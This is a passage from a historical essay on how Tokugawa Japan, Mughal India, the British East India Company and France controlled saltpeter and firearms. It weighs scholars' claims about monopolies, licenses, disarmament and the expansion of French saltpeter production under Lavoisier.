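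The history of ordinary guns supports Astroth less well. Smiths knew about flintlocks, which strike a spark from a flint instead of using a burning cord, and occasionally made them. Samurai Archives suggests that the matchlock may have survived because it had less recoil. According to Perrin, a shogun was not interested when Dutch traders offered him flintlock pistols, although no rule prevented him from having them. The domains began studying Western guns after an American fleet arrived in 1853, but hardly anyone in Kunitomo joined them.

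Sakai's order books also contradict the claim that manufacture ended. The Inoue workshop received about 30 orders for new guns a year in the early 1750s and more than 200 by the early 1840s. In 1842 Sakai's 19 gunmaking houses had 239 lords and senior retainers of the shogun as regular customers, and in 1861–63 they took orders for more than 1,500 guns. Yabuta attributes the recovery to a government campaign to revive the martial arts in the 1790s and to fear of Russian ships. The smiths were still reporting their orders to the magistrate during the recovery, so the reporting rules had not caused the earlier low sales.

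Astroth's claim about the kind of gun Japan made is better supported. Sakai's smiths responded to the new demand by making more matchlocks and, from the 1840s, bigger ones. By the middle of the century the shogunate, short of money and worried about its weapons, was urging the lords to make their own. Orders at Sakai collapsed after 1865 as Western rifles replaced the matchlock.

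## Mughal India: licensed saltpeter and an armed countryside

The Tokugawa shoguns tracked guns through the smiths who made them, but the Mughal emperors paid more attention to saltpeter. They ruled most of northern India from the sixteenth century until their empire broke up in the eighteenth. Their empire probably made more saltpeter than any other country, mostly in Bihar, a province on the Ganges.

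Fifteenth-century Persian dictionaries cited by Frey show that, before the Mughals, the rulers of Bengal and neighboring Jaunpur ran saltpeter as a state monopoly under their chief merchants. Under the Mughal emperor Akbar (r. 1556–1605), commanders and soldiers probably arranged for their own powder. The Mughals took charge of saltpeter sometime between the 1580s and 1627.

### The nuniyas and the Patna merchants

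The nuniyas, who made saltpeter in Bihar, were very poor, and other villagers considered them unclean because of the materials they handled. English saltpetermen dug under other people's stables, but high-caste farmers in Bihar did not want nuniyas near their homes, so they let them take the farmers' cattle to rented, enclosed plots for a few hours a day. From mid-July to September the nuniyas plowed the cattle's urine into the ground. In October, after the rains, they scraped up the crust and boiled it in clay pots at a family furnace, or *kothi*. Men dug the earth, while women and children collected fuel and tended the fires.

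A British observer in the nineteenth century estimated that a family working six to nine months a year could make 634 to 1,155 kilograms of raw saltpeter. This is 20 to 30 maunds, a local unit that weighed about 32 to 38 kilograms around Patna, the capital of Bihar. Refining removed roughly half of the raw saltpeter. *Saltpetre Trade and Industry in Bengal Subah, 1650-1720* (Chaudhuri 1973) summarizes a Dutch report of 1688 that put Bihar's output at 226,200 maunds of raw saltpeter a year. If families worked at the same rate in 1688, this output required 7,500 to 11,300 of them.

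Agents called *asamiyas* advanced money to the nuniyas, who repaid them in saltpeter under yearly contracts. The asamiyas delivered it to the *dadani* merchants of Patna, who financed the trade and dealt with the European companies. As at Niğde in Anatolia, the advances committed the saltpeter to a buyer before anyone had made it. An asamiya also had to post a bond of up to 1,000 rupees, about £100, to guarantee that he would not take bribes from a rival company.

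Official interference could disrupt these arrangements. When officials demanded too much, the asamiyas sometimes hid, and the companies had to buy from merchants who charged more. In 1681 one merchant refused to match the asamiyas' price because of the trouble he had with the nawab (the provincial governor) and his officers.

### Licenses, first purchase and the yearly farm

The emperor had the right to buy saltpeter first at the start of each season. Before a campaign in 1629, Shah Jahan ordered about 234 tons. This took most of the supply available at Agra, the imperial capital, and left the English and Dutch companies to compete for the rest.

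Other buyers needed a license. Sangar (2000), in *Case of a failed monopoly*, quotes a letter of March 1628 in which English agents at Agra reported that the emperor had forbidden both companies to buy or transport saltpeter without his authority. Two Englishmen were imprisoned in Agra castle for a day and a night before he gave them a license. In 1636 the English at Surat, on the west coast, described saltpeter as a "prohibited commodity" for which buyers had always paid "some acknowledgement" to the local governor. In practice, the prohibition was often a way of charging for permission. The price of a license rose as the Mughals' chief merchants learned how much the foreigners wanted saltpeter.

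Shah Jahan also sold saltpeter himself. In 1655 he had 10,000 double maunds in store at Ahmedabad, in Gujarat, and the English complained that it was full of salt. They could not buy from anyone else in his territory until he had sold it all.

In Bihar the nawab controlled saltpeter through a monopoly farm. He granted it every year, usually to the same chief merchant, who supervised the dadani merchants. Only a few dadani merchants and their agents had permission to buy saltpeter from the makers. In theory all of it went to Patna, where the chief merchant sold it to a closed group of licensed customers.

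Few nuniyas had a license to make saltpeter. Most could legally make only culinary salt, but the process was almost the same, so an inspector would have had trouble proving which a family had been making. Even a small illegal diversion mattered, because one family's yearly output, at the lowest estimate, would yield about 250 kilograms of refined saltpeter. That was enough for some 340 kilograms of powder, or more than 30,000 musket shots at ten grams each.

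In *The political economy of the Ganga River*, Jha (2013) finds hardly any restrictions on the sale of saltpeter. He argues that the zamindars, landholders who often had their own armed followers, could easily have bought it on the open market if nobody was already making it on their land. Frey's account of tightly controlled production, which seems to contradict this, is mainly about the export trade, whose barges carried 150 to 200 tons each and were easy to watch. A zamindar who wanted a few sacks could have bought them without going through the Patna merchants.

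Some governors of Bengal wanted the whole saltpeter trade for themselves. According to Chaudhuri, Mir Jumla tried to monopolize it but had little success. The next governor, Shaista Khan, sent agents to Patna who obstructed European purchases. When the English appealed to him, he demanded 20,000 maunds from them for a war against Arakan, a kingdom on the coast of what is now Myanmar. In 1699 Prince Azim-us-Shan also cited a war with Arakan when he sent an agent to buy between 40,000 and 50,000 maunds. He hoped to double an investment of 100,000 rupees, but the plan failed. Chaudhuri, relying on English company records, treats both wars as pretexts, but the Mughals did take Chittagong from Arakan in 1666, so Shaista Khan had a real use for powder.

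### How the European companies bought saltpeter

At Hugli, the river port in Bengal, saltpeter cost about 1¼ rupees a maund in 1650 and about 5 rupees in 1719–20. Chaudhuri attributes the rise mainly to competition among the European companies. From the 1680s on, the Patna merchants also refused to let the companies play them off against each other.

The English and Dutch companies could cooperate against a merchant when it suited them. In 1684 two merchants bought up refined saltpeter for interlopers, private European traders who ignored the companies' monopolies. The interlopers never arrived, and creditors pressed the merchants for money. The companies agreed not to buy any of the merchants' saltpeter, as a warning to others.

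According to Frey, rumors that the Mughals might agree to the Ottoman request to turn away Christian buyers also roughly doubled the price at Patna in the early eighteenth century, and it stayed high after the rumors died away. Chaudhuri's figures show a smaller, briefer rise. The English company paid about 4 rupees a maund for most of the first two decades of the century, apart from a temporary rise to 6 in 1712–13. The two accounts may describe different years, or prices at Patna may have risen more than the company's average cost. Either way, the Mughals did not impose a lasting embargo.

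In 1736 the French, Dutch and English companies signed a treaty to share the saltpeter in fixed proportions. Joseph François Dupleix, the French agent, had brought the companies together during a political crisis a few years earlier. They placed the asamiyas under joint control and shut out Danish, Swedish and Austrian merchants. But the treaty did not cover transport. The Dutch gained control of the boats that carried saltpeter to the coast and increased their share from 978 to 1,631 tons a year. Chatterjee (1992), in *Trade and Darbar Politics in the Bengal Subah, 1733–1757*, notes that in 1740 saltpeter merchants, encouraged by the Dutch, used armed men to seize a stock that the English and Dutch were supposed to share.

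Alivardi Khan, who ruled Bengal and Bihar from 1740 to 1756, wanted to curb the foreign companies before their rivalry led to war, as it had in southern India. He sold the saltpeter monopoly to a merchant named Amir Chand and gave Amir's brother military and judicial authority over the main saltpeter district, so one family could set the terms of sale and enforce them with troops and courts. By 1750 the English company owed the brothers 1.6 million rupees. The brothers or another merchant close to the ruler held the monopoly until the company won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and then took it over.

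### Muskets outside the state's control

The Mughal state had far less control over guns. Frey concludes from the *A'in-i Akbari*, a survey of the empire by Akbar's adviser Abu al-Fazl, that the state controlled only a fraction of the firearms in Akbar's realm. The survey does not count privately held guns, so the size of that fraction is unknown.

Historians often call the Mughal state a "gunpowder empire," a term associated with Marshall Hodgson. As Frey explains it, Hodgson meant a state that monopolized firepower in order to demilitarize local elites. Frey rejects the label for the Mughals because their local elites stayed well armed and could defy the government. Jha doubts it because the Mughal army relied mainly on cavalry and, in his view, got its powder too haphazardly for gunpowder to have been the basis of the empire.

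Iqtidar Alam Khan argues in *Gunpowder and Firearms* (2004) that muskets at first helped the central government control the empire's resources. But they also spread among peasant communities, and he links this to growing rural militancy and the later decline of the empire. Meanwhile, the state's own weapons were becoming obsolete, and its artillery failed against the Persians at Qandahar in 1652–53 and at Karnal in 1739.

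Mughal officials tried to restrict muskets. The historian Jadunath Sarkar summarized a manual with instructions for *faujdars*, the commanders who policed the districts, to stop blacksmiths from making matchlocks. This was a much more direct internal control than a saltpeter license. The instruction implies that blacksmiths were making matchlocks, and a faujdar with a few hundred horsemen could not have watched every forge in his district.

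Dirk Kolff's *Naukar, Rajput and Sepoy* (1990), a study of soldiering in northern India, helps explain why disarmament was unrealistic. Many peasants owned weapons and hired themselves out as soldiers when there was little work in the fields. According to the *A'in-i Akbari*, the zamindars could raise more than 4.4 million men. This was a potential force that never assembled, and most of the men would have had swords, spears or bows. Still, Kolff argues that so many armed people were as much the government's rivals as its subjects, and that no government could monopolize force among them.

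The Mughals also needed these men and, like the Ottomans, could not easily disarm villagers they might want to hire. The eastern Ganges plain supplied infantry to Sher Shah, then to the Mughals and eventually to the British. It was also the main saltpeter region, and recruits from Bihar came from a place where thousands of families knew how to make saltpeter.

Zamindars could get heavier weapons from Europeans. In 1709 Mughal officials accused the Dutch of supplying powder and lead to a local raja for use against the emperor. In 1717 the nawab had a heavy cannon pulled out of a river and accused the Dutch at Patna of giving it to the chief of Bhojpur. Two years later a nawab at Patna, who was fighting a rebellious chief at Bhojpur, asked the Dutch for twelve cannon and a loan of 50,000 rupees. Jha, who found these cases in Dutch records, argues that Bihar's zamindars used wealth from the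 export trade, which the Mughals taxed, to take control of the Ganges and cut the flow of revenue to the emperor.

### Revenue, army supply or disarmament

Most of the controls make sense as ways of raising money. Officials sold licenses, granted the farm each year and made the English wait until the emperor's poor stock had sold. When a nawab's demands drove the English out of Patna early in the eighteenth century, he missed the revenue and lured them back, which suggests that keeping saltpeter from Europeans was not his main aim.

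Restrictions on saltpeter were sometimes meant to keep it from foreigners. In 1646 Prince Aurangzeb, then viceroy of Gujarat, banned sales because he thought the Europeans would use the powder against Turkey. But that same year the head of the English trading post at Surat wrote that the best saltpeter came from Ahmedabad, in Aurangzeb's province, and that his company was refining it there. The ban evidently did little lasting damage to the trade.

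Army supply was a more persistent concern, and it explains the emperor's right of first purchase. It mattered to the Mughals' enemies too. In 1666 the king of Golconda, a southern state at war with Aurangzeb, took all the available saltpeter, including much of what brokers had promised the English. But Bihar produced so much saltpeter that the Mughal army needed only a small part of it. According to the Dutch report of 1688, the powder works at Patna kept 7,000 of the 127,238 maunds that remained after refining, and 105,238 were left for export. Those 7,000 maunds could have made at least 300 tons of powder, about as much as Istanbul's two main works could have produced in a year in the 1570s.

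There is little sign that the saltpeter licenses had anything to do with disarming villagers, though the evidence comes mostly from European merchants, who recorded the rules that affected their own purchases. Licensing saltpeter would have been a poor way to disarm villagers anyway. Even at 5 rupees a maund, one rupee bought enough for more than 800 musket shots, so the higher prices of the eighteenth century would hardly have stopped a village from defending itself. The order against blacksmiths, which concerned guns, is much better evidence of an attempt at disarmament.

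By the 1730s the nawabs at Patna could not rely on the saltpeter trade they taxed to supply their own troops. In 1732 a nawab wanted 500 maunds of saltpeter from the Dutch for his powder mill, and a Dutch captain put his guards on alert in case the nawab's men tried to seize it. When the Marathas, a power from western India, raided Bengal in 1743, the nawab asked the Dutch for three or four maunds of gunpowder, less than 200 kilograms. The next year he posted horsemen at the gate of the English trading station and demanded 20,000 maunds of saltpeter.

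## British India: the East India Company's saltpeter monopoly

In the early 1750s the East India Company was one of several customers of the merchants who held Bihar's saltpeter monopoly. Frey estimates that it bought about 2,200 tons a year. The Company then learned that Siraj-ud-Daulah, the nawab of Bengal, was negotiating with the French. According to the National Army Museum, the Company's commander, Robert Clive, and a family of Bengal bankers who feared for their wealth secretly offered to make one of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, ruler in his place. Clive won the Battle of Plassey on 23 June 1757, and Mir Jafar took power. He soon found a pretext to grant the Company a perpetual monopoly over all the saltpeter made in his territory.

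The British had already attacked the French trading station at Chandernagore, which put the French company out of the trade and left the Dutch as the remaining rival. Khwajah Wajid, an Armenian merchant who had once held the saltpeter monopoly, conspired with the Dutch to bring troops to Bengal. According to British Online Archives' *Shaping the Jewel in the Crown*, by 1759 Mir Jafar was tired of being a puppet and was also seeking Dutch help. The Company's army ambushed the Dutch force at Bedara shortly after it arrived. Between 1758 and 1763, British ships carried almost all the saltpeter that went from India to Europe.

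The Company's hold on Bihar was still insecure. When war broke out again in 1763, the Company's opponents overran the trading station at Patna, and the saltpeter trade stopped until the Company won the Battle of Buxar in 1764. A treaty the next year gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and Bihar.

The Company then ran the monopoly much as the nawabs had. The asamiyas and dadani merchants stayed on as middlemen, though the Company's Board of Trade now dictated their terms. The Company's agent at Patna collected the tax on each family furnace, which had previously gone to the holder of the monopoly farm. Indian banking houses in Patna and Banaras financed much of the trade.

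### How much of the world's saltpeter Britain held

Frey writes that the conquest of Bengal gave Britain control of 70 percent of the world's saltpeter production. Reviews in History gives the same share in its account of Cressy's book. Roy (2025) repeats the figure in *American War of Independence and British Imperialism in South Asia*, citing only Frey.

The calculation starts from exports. In the 1770s European ships carried about 4,500 tons of saltpeter a year out of India, 90 percent of it through Calcutta. Frey assumes that total Indian output was at least half as much again, or about 6,750 tons. He puts the rest of the world at 2,800 tons, made up of about 1,500 in Europe, 1,000 in East and Southeast Asia and 300 in the Middle East. The share depends on which of these figures one compares:

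| Indian saltpeter counted | Tons a year | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Indian output | 6,750 | World output of 9,550 tons | 71% |
| All exports in European ships | 4,500 | Supply outside India of 7,300 tons | 62% |
| Exports through Calcutta | 4,050 | Supply outside India of 7,300 tons | 55% |

The 70 percent in the first row covers the whole of India, but the Company ruled only part of it in the 1770s. Villagers also made saltpeter in Awadh (a kingdom west of Bihar), around Lahore and in the south. The other two rows are better measures of what Britain could withhold from other countries.

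The export figure is probably the most reliable of the estimates. The Company's own purchases in the 1750s, the 1,600 tons a year it later allowed the Dutch, and about 350 tons bought by the Danes add up to nearly 4,200 tons. The figure for East Asia is little more than a guess. Frey says there is no way of knowing what the region produced, and half of China's provinces had saltpeter grounds. If East and Southeast Asia produced 3,000 tons instead of 1,000, India's share of world output would fall to 58 percent.

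Weights are another problem because the maund varied from about 27 to 44 kilograms depending on who was using it, and some of the conversions in Frey's article are clearly wrong. Frey writes that Calcutta handled 15,252 tons a year between 1815 and 1830, a third of the wartime amount, which would mean some 46,000 tons a year during the Napoleonic Wars. But the Company delivered only about 50,000 tons to Britain in total from 1793 to 1809. Frey also says that India kept its 70 percent share in the 1780s because its exports more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that the Company cut production as far as it could from 1780 to 1793.

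Britain's share of the saltpeter for sale was higher than any of these percentages. Poland exported only 35 tons through Danzig in 1771, and Russia had about 320 tons a year to spare. A government that relied on imports had nowhere else to buy on the same scale, so Britain could restrict its supply by controlling Indian saltpeter, even if the 70 percent estimate is too high.

### Selling to rivals

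France was the first country to suffer from the monopoly. Cut off from India during the Seven Years' War (1756–63), it had to collect saltpeter at home and made about 725 tons of gunpowder a year, roughly half of what the French thought they needed. According to Cressy, they blamed their defeat on the shortage.

A defeated government had good reason to prefer this explanation to one that blamed its commanders. Britain also had the stronger navy, with 38 percent of the world's naval tonnage in 1763 by Roy's figures, compared with 30 percent for France and Spain together. Having only half the powder it wanted must have hurt France, but British sea power would have hurt it even with a full supply, and also helped keep France from getting Indian saltpeter.

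After the war the Company let the French and Dutch buy saltpeter again, in quantities it set. The Dutch could have 1,600 tons a year at cost and bid for more at auction. They once shipped 1,250 tons from Patna in six vessels, three bound for Holland and three for Batavia (now Jakarta), their Asian headquarters. Their profit after expenses was 15 to 20 percent, much less than the 200 percent they had made earlier, but enough to keep them buying.

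Frey concludes that Britain wanted to raise revenue and make its rivals completely dependent on India for saltpeter, not to starve them of it. The Dutch allowance fits the aim of dependence better than that of revenue, since the Company could not have earned much by selling at cost.

Britain could also revoke these rights in wartime, and did so when France and the Netherlands entered the American Revolutionary War. The Dutch lost several years of deliveries, but in 1786–87 they shipped an unusually large 2,500 tons, much of it stock that had built up in Bengal during the war. France had used the years of peace to expand its own production. European governments also tried to stockpile saltpeter between wars, which was easy while Britain was willing to sell. Britain's policy of keeping customers dependent on its saltpeter therefore gave them time to prepare for the next embargo.

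Britain denied its enemies Indian saltpeter more thoroughly in the wars with France after 1793, though France still fought on until 1815. When the French overran Holland in 1795, the British seized the Dutch stations in India, and during a war with Denmark in 1801 they occupied the Danish ones. Britain also had enough powder to supply others. Between 1808 and 1811 the Royal Navy delivered 336,000 muskets and 60 million cartridges to Spanish guerrillas fighting Napoleon. At ten grams of powder each, the cartridges would have taken about 600 tons.

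### Powder for the slave trade

The Company shipped more saltpeter than Britain's own forces needed. In a peaceful year the whole empire used about 900 tons of powder, while the Company shipped enough saltpeter to make about 3,600. Some of the surplus went into British stockpiles and some to continental buyers, usually through Hamburg.

British gunpowder also went to West Africa, where slave traders exchanged it for captives. Radburn (2023), in *The British Gunpowder Industry and the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, calculates that 12 percent of the powder made in Britain from 1698 to 1807 went to Africa. To estimate total output, he subtracted re-exports from Britain's saltpeter imports and multiplied the result by 1.43, because powder was about 70 percent saltpeter. This assumes all the remaining saltpeter went into gunpowder. If tanners and metalworkers used some of it, total output was lower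 than he estimated and Africa's share slightly higher.

The share rose to a third between 1786 and 1792, when Britain was at peace and its armed forces bought little. In the thirty years before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, Africans bought an average of a million pounds of British powder a year, or about 450 tons, compared with the 647 tons a year the British had used in the Seven Years' War.

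Merchants, most of them slave traders, founded gunpowder works near Bristol and Liverpool to supply the African market. They bought their saltpeter at the Company's twice-yearly auctions in London. African customers wanted coarse, hard-dried powder, because fine powder soaked up moisture in the tropics and could burst the cheap guns that British ships also sold them. The coarse powder cost about half as much as the best grades. None of the five works that Radburn studied supplied the British government before Britain abolished the slave trade.

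The British government occasionally restricted this trade to protect its own supply. During the Seven Years' War it limited the movement of powder, and in 1762 it banned shipments from Bristol to Liverpool. The restrictions encouraged Liverpool merchants to make their own powder at a works twenty miles up the River Mersey. But Britain, which had the best access to saltpeter of any country, made no general attempt to keep Africans unarmed. By the time of abolition its ships were bringing them about 200,000 guns a year, making it one of the largest suppliers of weapons to people outside its control.

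*The Nitrate That Shaped the World*, a thesis on Indian saltpeter between 1700 and 1850, argues that powder made from it influenced the scale of the slave trade and helped Liverpool and Bristol grow. Radburn's findings support a more limited version of this argument. Powder made up only about 5 percent of the value of the goods that traders exchanged for captives, although the guns among them would have been useless without it. He also finds that the slave trade spread powder-making beyond London but was not the industry's main source of growth.

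### Closing the works of Indian rulers

The Company at first let its allies make fixed amounts of saltpeter. It allowed the raja of Banaras about 176 tons a year for local use. Frey thinks much of this went into fireworks, but it was enough for some 230 tons of powder, or more than 20 million musket shots. The Company would not have allowed him so much if it had wanted to disarm him.

The Company later encouraged Indian rulers to close their saltpeter works and take a yearly supply from the Company instead, which gave it more control over them. It treated nuniyas who worked without its license or sold to private buyers as smugglers. By the 1790s most nuniyas in areas under direct or indirect British control had lost their livelihood, gone to work for the Company or begun making saltpeter in secret. Nobody knows how many were in each group, which matters because secret makers could still supply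 a village or a local chief.

Merchants also traded some saltpeter outside the Company's control, carrying it from Awadh through Banaras and Mirzapur to central India, where they exchanged it for iron ore. The British Resident in Awadh, who represented the Company at the ruler's court, briefly set up his own saltpeter monopoly and made a fortune selling to the Company.

Frey argues that control of India's internal saltpeter trade played a major role in demilitarizing South Asia in the early nineteenth century. He cites evidence from Mysore, a southern kingdom that fought four wars against the Company. When the British took the Mysorean fort of Sadashivagarh on the west coast in 1799, they found 100,000 musket balls, enough powder to fire a quarter of them, and no saltpeter. Frey considers this fort fairly well supplied by the standards of the time. An 888-man Company battalion in Madras fired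 35,796 rounds in routine drills in 1818–19, more than the fort had powder to fire.

The fort is weaker evidence about the saltpeter monopoly than it first appears. Frey himself notes that European arsenals also often held too much shot and too little powder, partly because armies preferred to mix powder fresh. Mysore was losing a war, so the garrison might also have used up its powder or sent it elsewhere. Mysore also did not have to rely on Bihar for saltpeter, because southern India had its own saltpeter grounds in districts such as Salem and Coimbatore.

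### How Indian states made their own powder

The Company's strongest opponents all had powder works, and its monopoly in Bihar did not stop them from getting materials. *Production of Gunpowder in Early Modern India, 1757-1849* (Chowdhury 2017) lists factories in Mysore at Seringapatam, Bangalore, Chitaldurg and Bednur. Tipu Sultan, who ruled the kingdom from 1782 to 1799, employed French mechanics to supervise production and imported sulfur from Muscat, in Arabia. Mahadji Sindia, one of the leaders of the Marathas, brought saltpeter and sulfur from Bikaner, in the northwestern desert, to make powder at Agra. The Sikh ruler Ranjit Singh got his saltpeter from Lahore, his own capital.

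Mysore's foreign suppliers were easier to cut off. Haidar Ali, Tipu's father, received military stores from the French through Mahé, a small port on the west coast. Roy lists the British capture of Mahé among Haidar's reasons for declaring war in 1780. That September, 23 years after Plassey, his army defeated a Company force at Pollilur. Mysore was clearly not short of powder then, whatever its forts held in 1799.

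Indian states seem to have made worse powder than the Company did. After the Second Anglo-Sikh War of 1848–49, the Company tested captured Sikh powder against powder made in 1846 at its own mill at Ishapore, near Calcutta. Testers fired a shell from an eight-inch mortar six times with each kind, using two ounces of powder per shot. The Ishapore powder threw the shell 75.5 yards on average, and the Sikh powder only 19. The Sikh results were also less consistent, ranging from 13 to 31 yards.

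Chowdhury concludes that better powder gave the Company a technological lead and, eventually, repeated victories. The test does not fully support this, because the powder came from a defeated army and might have been old or damp, and because it cannot show what Maratha or Mysorean powder was like fifty years earlier. But a fourfold difference in range is too large to dismiss, and it has a plausible explanation. Ishapore boiled its saltpeter twice and used a press and rollers that weighed almost six tons each, while Indian states did not purify their ingredients as thoroughly.

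If that explanation is right, the Sikhs needed better refineries and mills more than they needed saltpeter, so the Company's advantage came from skill and equipment. The Company lacked that advantage at first. In its early mills, laborers ground the ingredients by hand in wooden mortars, often under an Indian powder maker with a European supervisor. The Company improved its mills over decades by importing models from Britain, testing powder regularly and exchanging reports between Bengal, Bombay and Madras.

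Even with Bihar's saltpeter, the Company ran short of gunpowder. Its mill at Madras repeatedly failed to keep up in wartime, and Bengal had to send almost 600,000 pounds of powder south for one of the later wars with Mysore. By 1795 Ishapore was making about 80,000 pounds a month, or 435 tons a year. Chowdhury's figure of 445,000 pounds a month for 1800 is probably a mistake, because it comes to some 2,400 tons a year, one and a half times what the British used annually in the American Revolutionary War.

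Historians disagree about how much firepower contributed to British success in India. Chowdhury cites work by R. Balasubramaniam and Ruth Rhynas Brown, who compared British and Indian artillery and concluded that superior firepower was not a major factor before 1857. Roy stresses officers and money. Mysore and the Marathas relied on European mercenaries to command their modernized troops and never set up academies to train their own officers. The Company had the revenue of Bengal, and its army there grew from 6,680 men in 1763 to 52,400 in 1782.

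This evidence gives only limited support to the claim that the saltpeter monopoly demilitarized India. The monopoly probably weakened smaller rulers who had closed their works and relied on a yearly delivery from Calcutta. But rulers who agreed to this were usually already under British control, so their lack of saltpeter was more a result of defeat than a cause. The large independent states kept making powder until the Company's armies conquered them.

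### What the monopoly cost the Company

The monopoly was a poor business. The price of saltpeter in Europe fell by half between 1763 and 1793, even though the Company held down production from 1780 to support the price. From 1772 to 1779, the Company made a profit of £14,262 to £26,146 on saltpeter in good years, but it lost money in most years. It covered some of its losses by selling to China.

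The British government added to the Company's difficulties by requiring it to sell a set amount of saltpeter in England every year at fixed prices. From 1793 to 1809 the Company delivered 25,168 tons to the government's Ordnance Office and roughly as much again to private powder mills. Under an act of 1791 it had to sell this saltpeter below cost, and it lost £436,000. The loss comes to about £9 a ton if it covers both groups of buyers, or £17 if it covers only the Ordnance Office.

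These losses exclude any Company earnings from selling saltpeter to the Dutch, French and Danes in Bengal, which Frey could not establish. Influential Company directors and shareholders owned many British powder mills, so they gained from low saltpeter prices and had little reason to want higher ones. In effect, the Company subsidized gunpowder for the British government and some of its own members.

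The directors gave up the monopoly with relief in 1811. British merchants whose Atlantic trade had suffered in the War of 1812 with the United States moved into Patna and sent record amounts of saltpeter to London. But the open market caused chaos in Bihar. Everyone from the nuniyas to the dadani merchants was used to working for the Company, and they resisted the uncertainty so strongly that the Company had to take the monopoly back in 1813. The nuniyas then asked for better pay, with limited success. When the Company later stopped trading altogether, Indian contractors took over the business.

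### From saltpeter to the Arms Act

The Company concentrated on saltpeter and left most privately owned guns alone. *Act XVIII* of 1841 required a license to export arms or military stores from the Company's territories, except for arms kept for private use. It also required a license to keep more than fifty pounds of gunpowder in one place, though fifty pounds was enough for over 2,000 musket shots.

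In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. The mutineers already had the Company's muskets, so control of saltpeter did little to protect against them. That year the government turned to regulating the possession of arms. The *Arms and Ammunition Act, 1857* required people to give notice of the arms they held, and officials prepared a register and issued certificates. Anyone who deliberately failed to give notice faced a fine of up to 500 rupees, and anyone who hid more arms than seemed reasonable for private use could go to prison for two years.

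Twenty years later the law still distinguished between "disarmed" districts and the rest of the country. In December 1877 Sir E. C. Bayley introduced a bill to extend licensing everywhere. According to the *Abstract of the Proceedings* of the Council of the Governor General of India, he said that one of its main objects was to control cheap imported firearms. Control of saltpeter could do little about these guns because they arrived ready-made. The bill would put duties on cheap guns. It would also require private sellers to notify the police, because people were buying guns for their own use and later selling them to the first person who made an offer.

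The same bill relaxed the rules on saltpeter. Bayley explained that poor definitions in the existing law had caused considerable inconvenience to the saltpeter trade. The bill put materials with civilian uses in a separate class, called military stores, with lighter restrictions. The version of *The Indian Arms Act* that later applied in Burma expressly excludes lead, sulfur and saltpeter from its definition of ammunition, though the government could still bring them under control by issuing a notice.

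The act of 1878 controlled both the production and the possession of arms. People needed a license to make, sell, import, export or carry arms, or to own a firearm. In the Burmese version, the penalty was up to three years in prison, or seven if the offender had tried to keep the offense secret. Magistrates could search houses, and the government could order a census of firearms in any area. People who did not want a license had three months to sell their guns or hand them in at a police station.

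In 1959 the Indian government, introducing its own *Arms Act*, stated that the 1878 law "was intended to disarm the entire nation." Bayley's account suggests a more selective aim. He promised to keep all the existing exemptions, which covered Europeans and Americans as well as certain chiefs, landholders and honorary magistrates. Other Indians could apply for a license, but officials decided who got one. The law thus kept guns available to the British and to Indians they trusted. Independent India kept the law until the new act took effect in 1962.

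## France, Sweden and Germany: replacing imported saltpeter

Once Britain controlled Bengal, other European states could buy Indian saltpeter only with British permission. France made the greatest effort to replace it with domestic saltpeter.

French kings had licensed saltpetermen since 1540. They dug in stables, sheepfolds, cellars and pigeon houses, scraped the damp walls of houses, and collected old plaster. Nobody could pull down a building until the saltpetermen had said which parts they wanted. By the eighteenth century they could set up their vats in a public hall or a private courtyard, and the local authorities had to provide them with firewood and carts. They usually returned to each place every three years.

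In 1665 Louis XIV's minister Colbert farmed out the whole business as a monopoly. Bret (1994), in *Lavoisier à la régie des poudres*, finds that the financiers who held it made huge profits, especially on hunting powder and powder for export. The treasury received very little, and the army and navy were short of powder. The company also profited well from saltpeter imported from India and Egypt, so it had little reason to look for more in France.

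Under Louis XIII, France produced about 3.5 million livres (some 1,700 tons) of saltpeter a year. By 1775 output had fallen by half, and imports from India met about half of France's needs. People resented the saltpetermen's digging, firewood was expensive, and the old saltpeter works of Lorraine had run out. Frey estimates that European saltpeter cost three times as much as Indian saltpeter, shipping included. Without their free carts and firewood, the French saltpetermen could hardly have competed.

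### Lavoisier and the powder administration

Turgot, the reforming finance minister, replaced the farm with a state powder administration, the Régie des Poudres, on 1 July 1775. Antoine Lavoisier, the leading French chemist, was one of its four directors. By Bret's account, he held the post from the start. Frey writes that he earned it by winning a prize for artificial saltpeter, but the Academy of Sciences announced that prize a month after the Régie was created, and its members, including Lavoisier, could not compete.

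The Academy had meant to award the prize in 1778, but the entries were so poor that it waited until 1782. The winners were the powder commissioner at Nancy and his brother, a doctor. The Academy published the winning essays in 1786, eleven years after announcing the competition.

Lavoisier began gathering information before the essays arrived. Less than two weeks before they took office, he and his colleagues sent the local powder commissioners 33 questions about how saltpeter formed and how people made it. Twenty of the replies survive and fill about 350 pages. He also sent a former officer of the French East India Company to study saltpeter in India and asked for information on nitre (saltpeter) beds in Austria and Malta. In 1777 the administration published instructions for building these beds, and over the next two years it issued guides to treating saltpeter liquor and making potash.

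Potash, which converts the calcium nitrate in saltpeter liquor into potassium nitrate, did more for output than the beds. An official named Riffault des Estres taught saltpetermen in Touraine, Anjou and Poitou to use it, and doubled production there in four years. Because the soil in these regions was already rich in nitrate, this took far less time than building up new beds.

The administration also changed who ran the works. Under the farm, commissioners had usually been well-connected local lawyers or merchants. From 1783, recruits studied mathematics, physics and chemistry in Paris, then trained at a refinery and a powder mill. The full course took two to four years. In *Lavoisier and the improvement of gunpowder production*, Mauskopf (1995) argues that this training was the main way Lavoisier's science improved French gunpowder.

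### How much more saltpeter France made

| Year | Saltpeter made in France, in tons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1775 | 832 | Reviews in History |
| 1776 | 881 | Frey |
| 1780 | about 1,240 | calculated from Bret |
| 1784 | 1,273 | both Frey and Reviews in History |
| 1788 | 1,812 | Frey |

The first two figures convert to almost exactly 1.7 and 1.8 million livres, so they probably come from round numbers in French accounts. The figure for 1788 is less certain, because another estimate puts output in 1789 at 3 million livres, or about 1,470 tons. But Bret also finds that production doubled in twelve years, which fits the higher figure better. Frey quotes an admirer's claim that Lavoisier had quintupled production, which is too high on any of these numbers. By 1788 Lavoisier had roughly restored output to its level under Louis XIII.

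This was still enough, on paper, for France to meet its estimated need for saltpeter from its own soil by 1780, five years after the reform. The estimate, from the 1750s, was about 1,500 tons of powder a year, which would have taken some 1,125 tons of saltpeter. France also had powder to spare for the American rebels, and by 1788 it had a stockpile of 2,265 tons, about two years' supply for its armed forces. It still imported several shiploads of Indian saltpeter a year, mainly for the best artillery powder.

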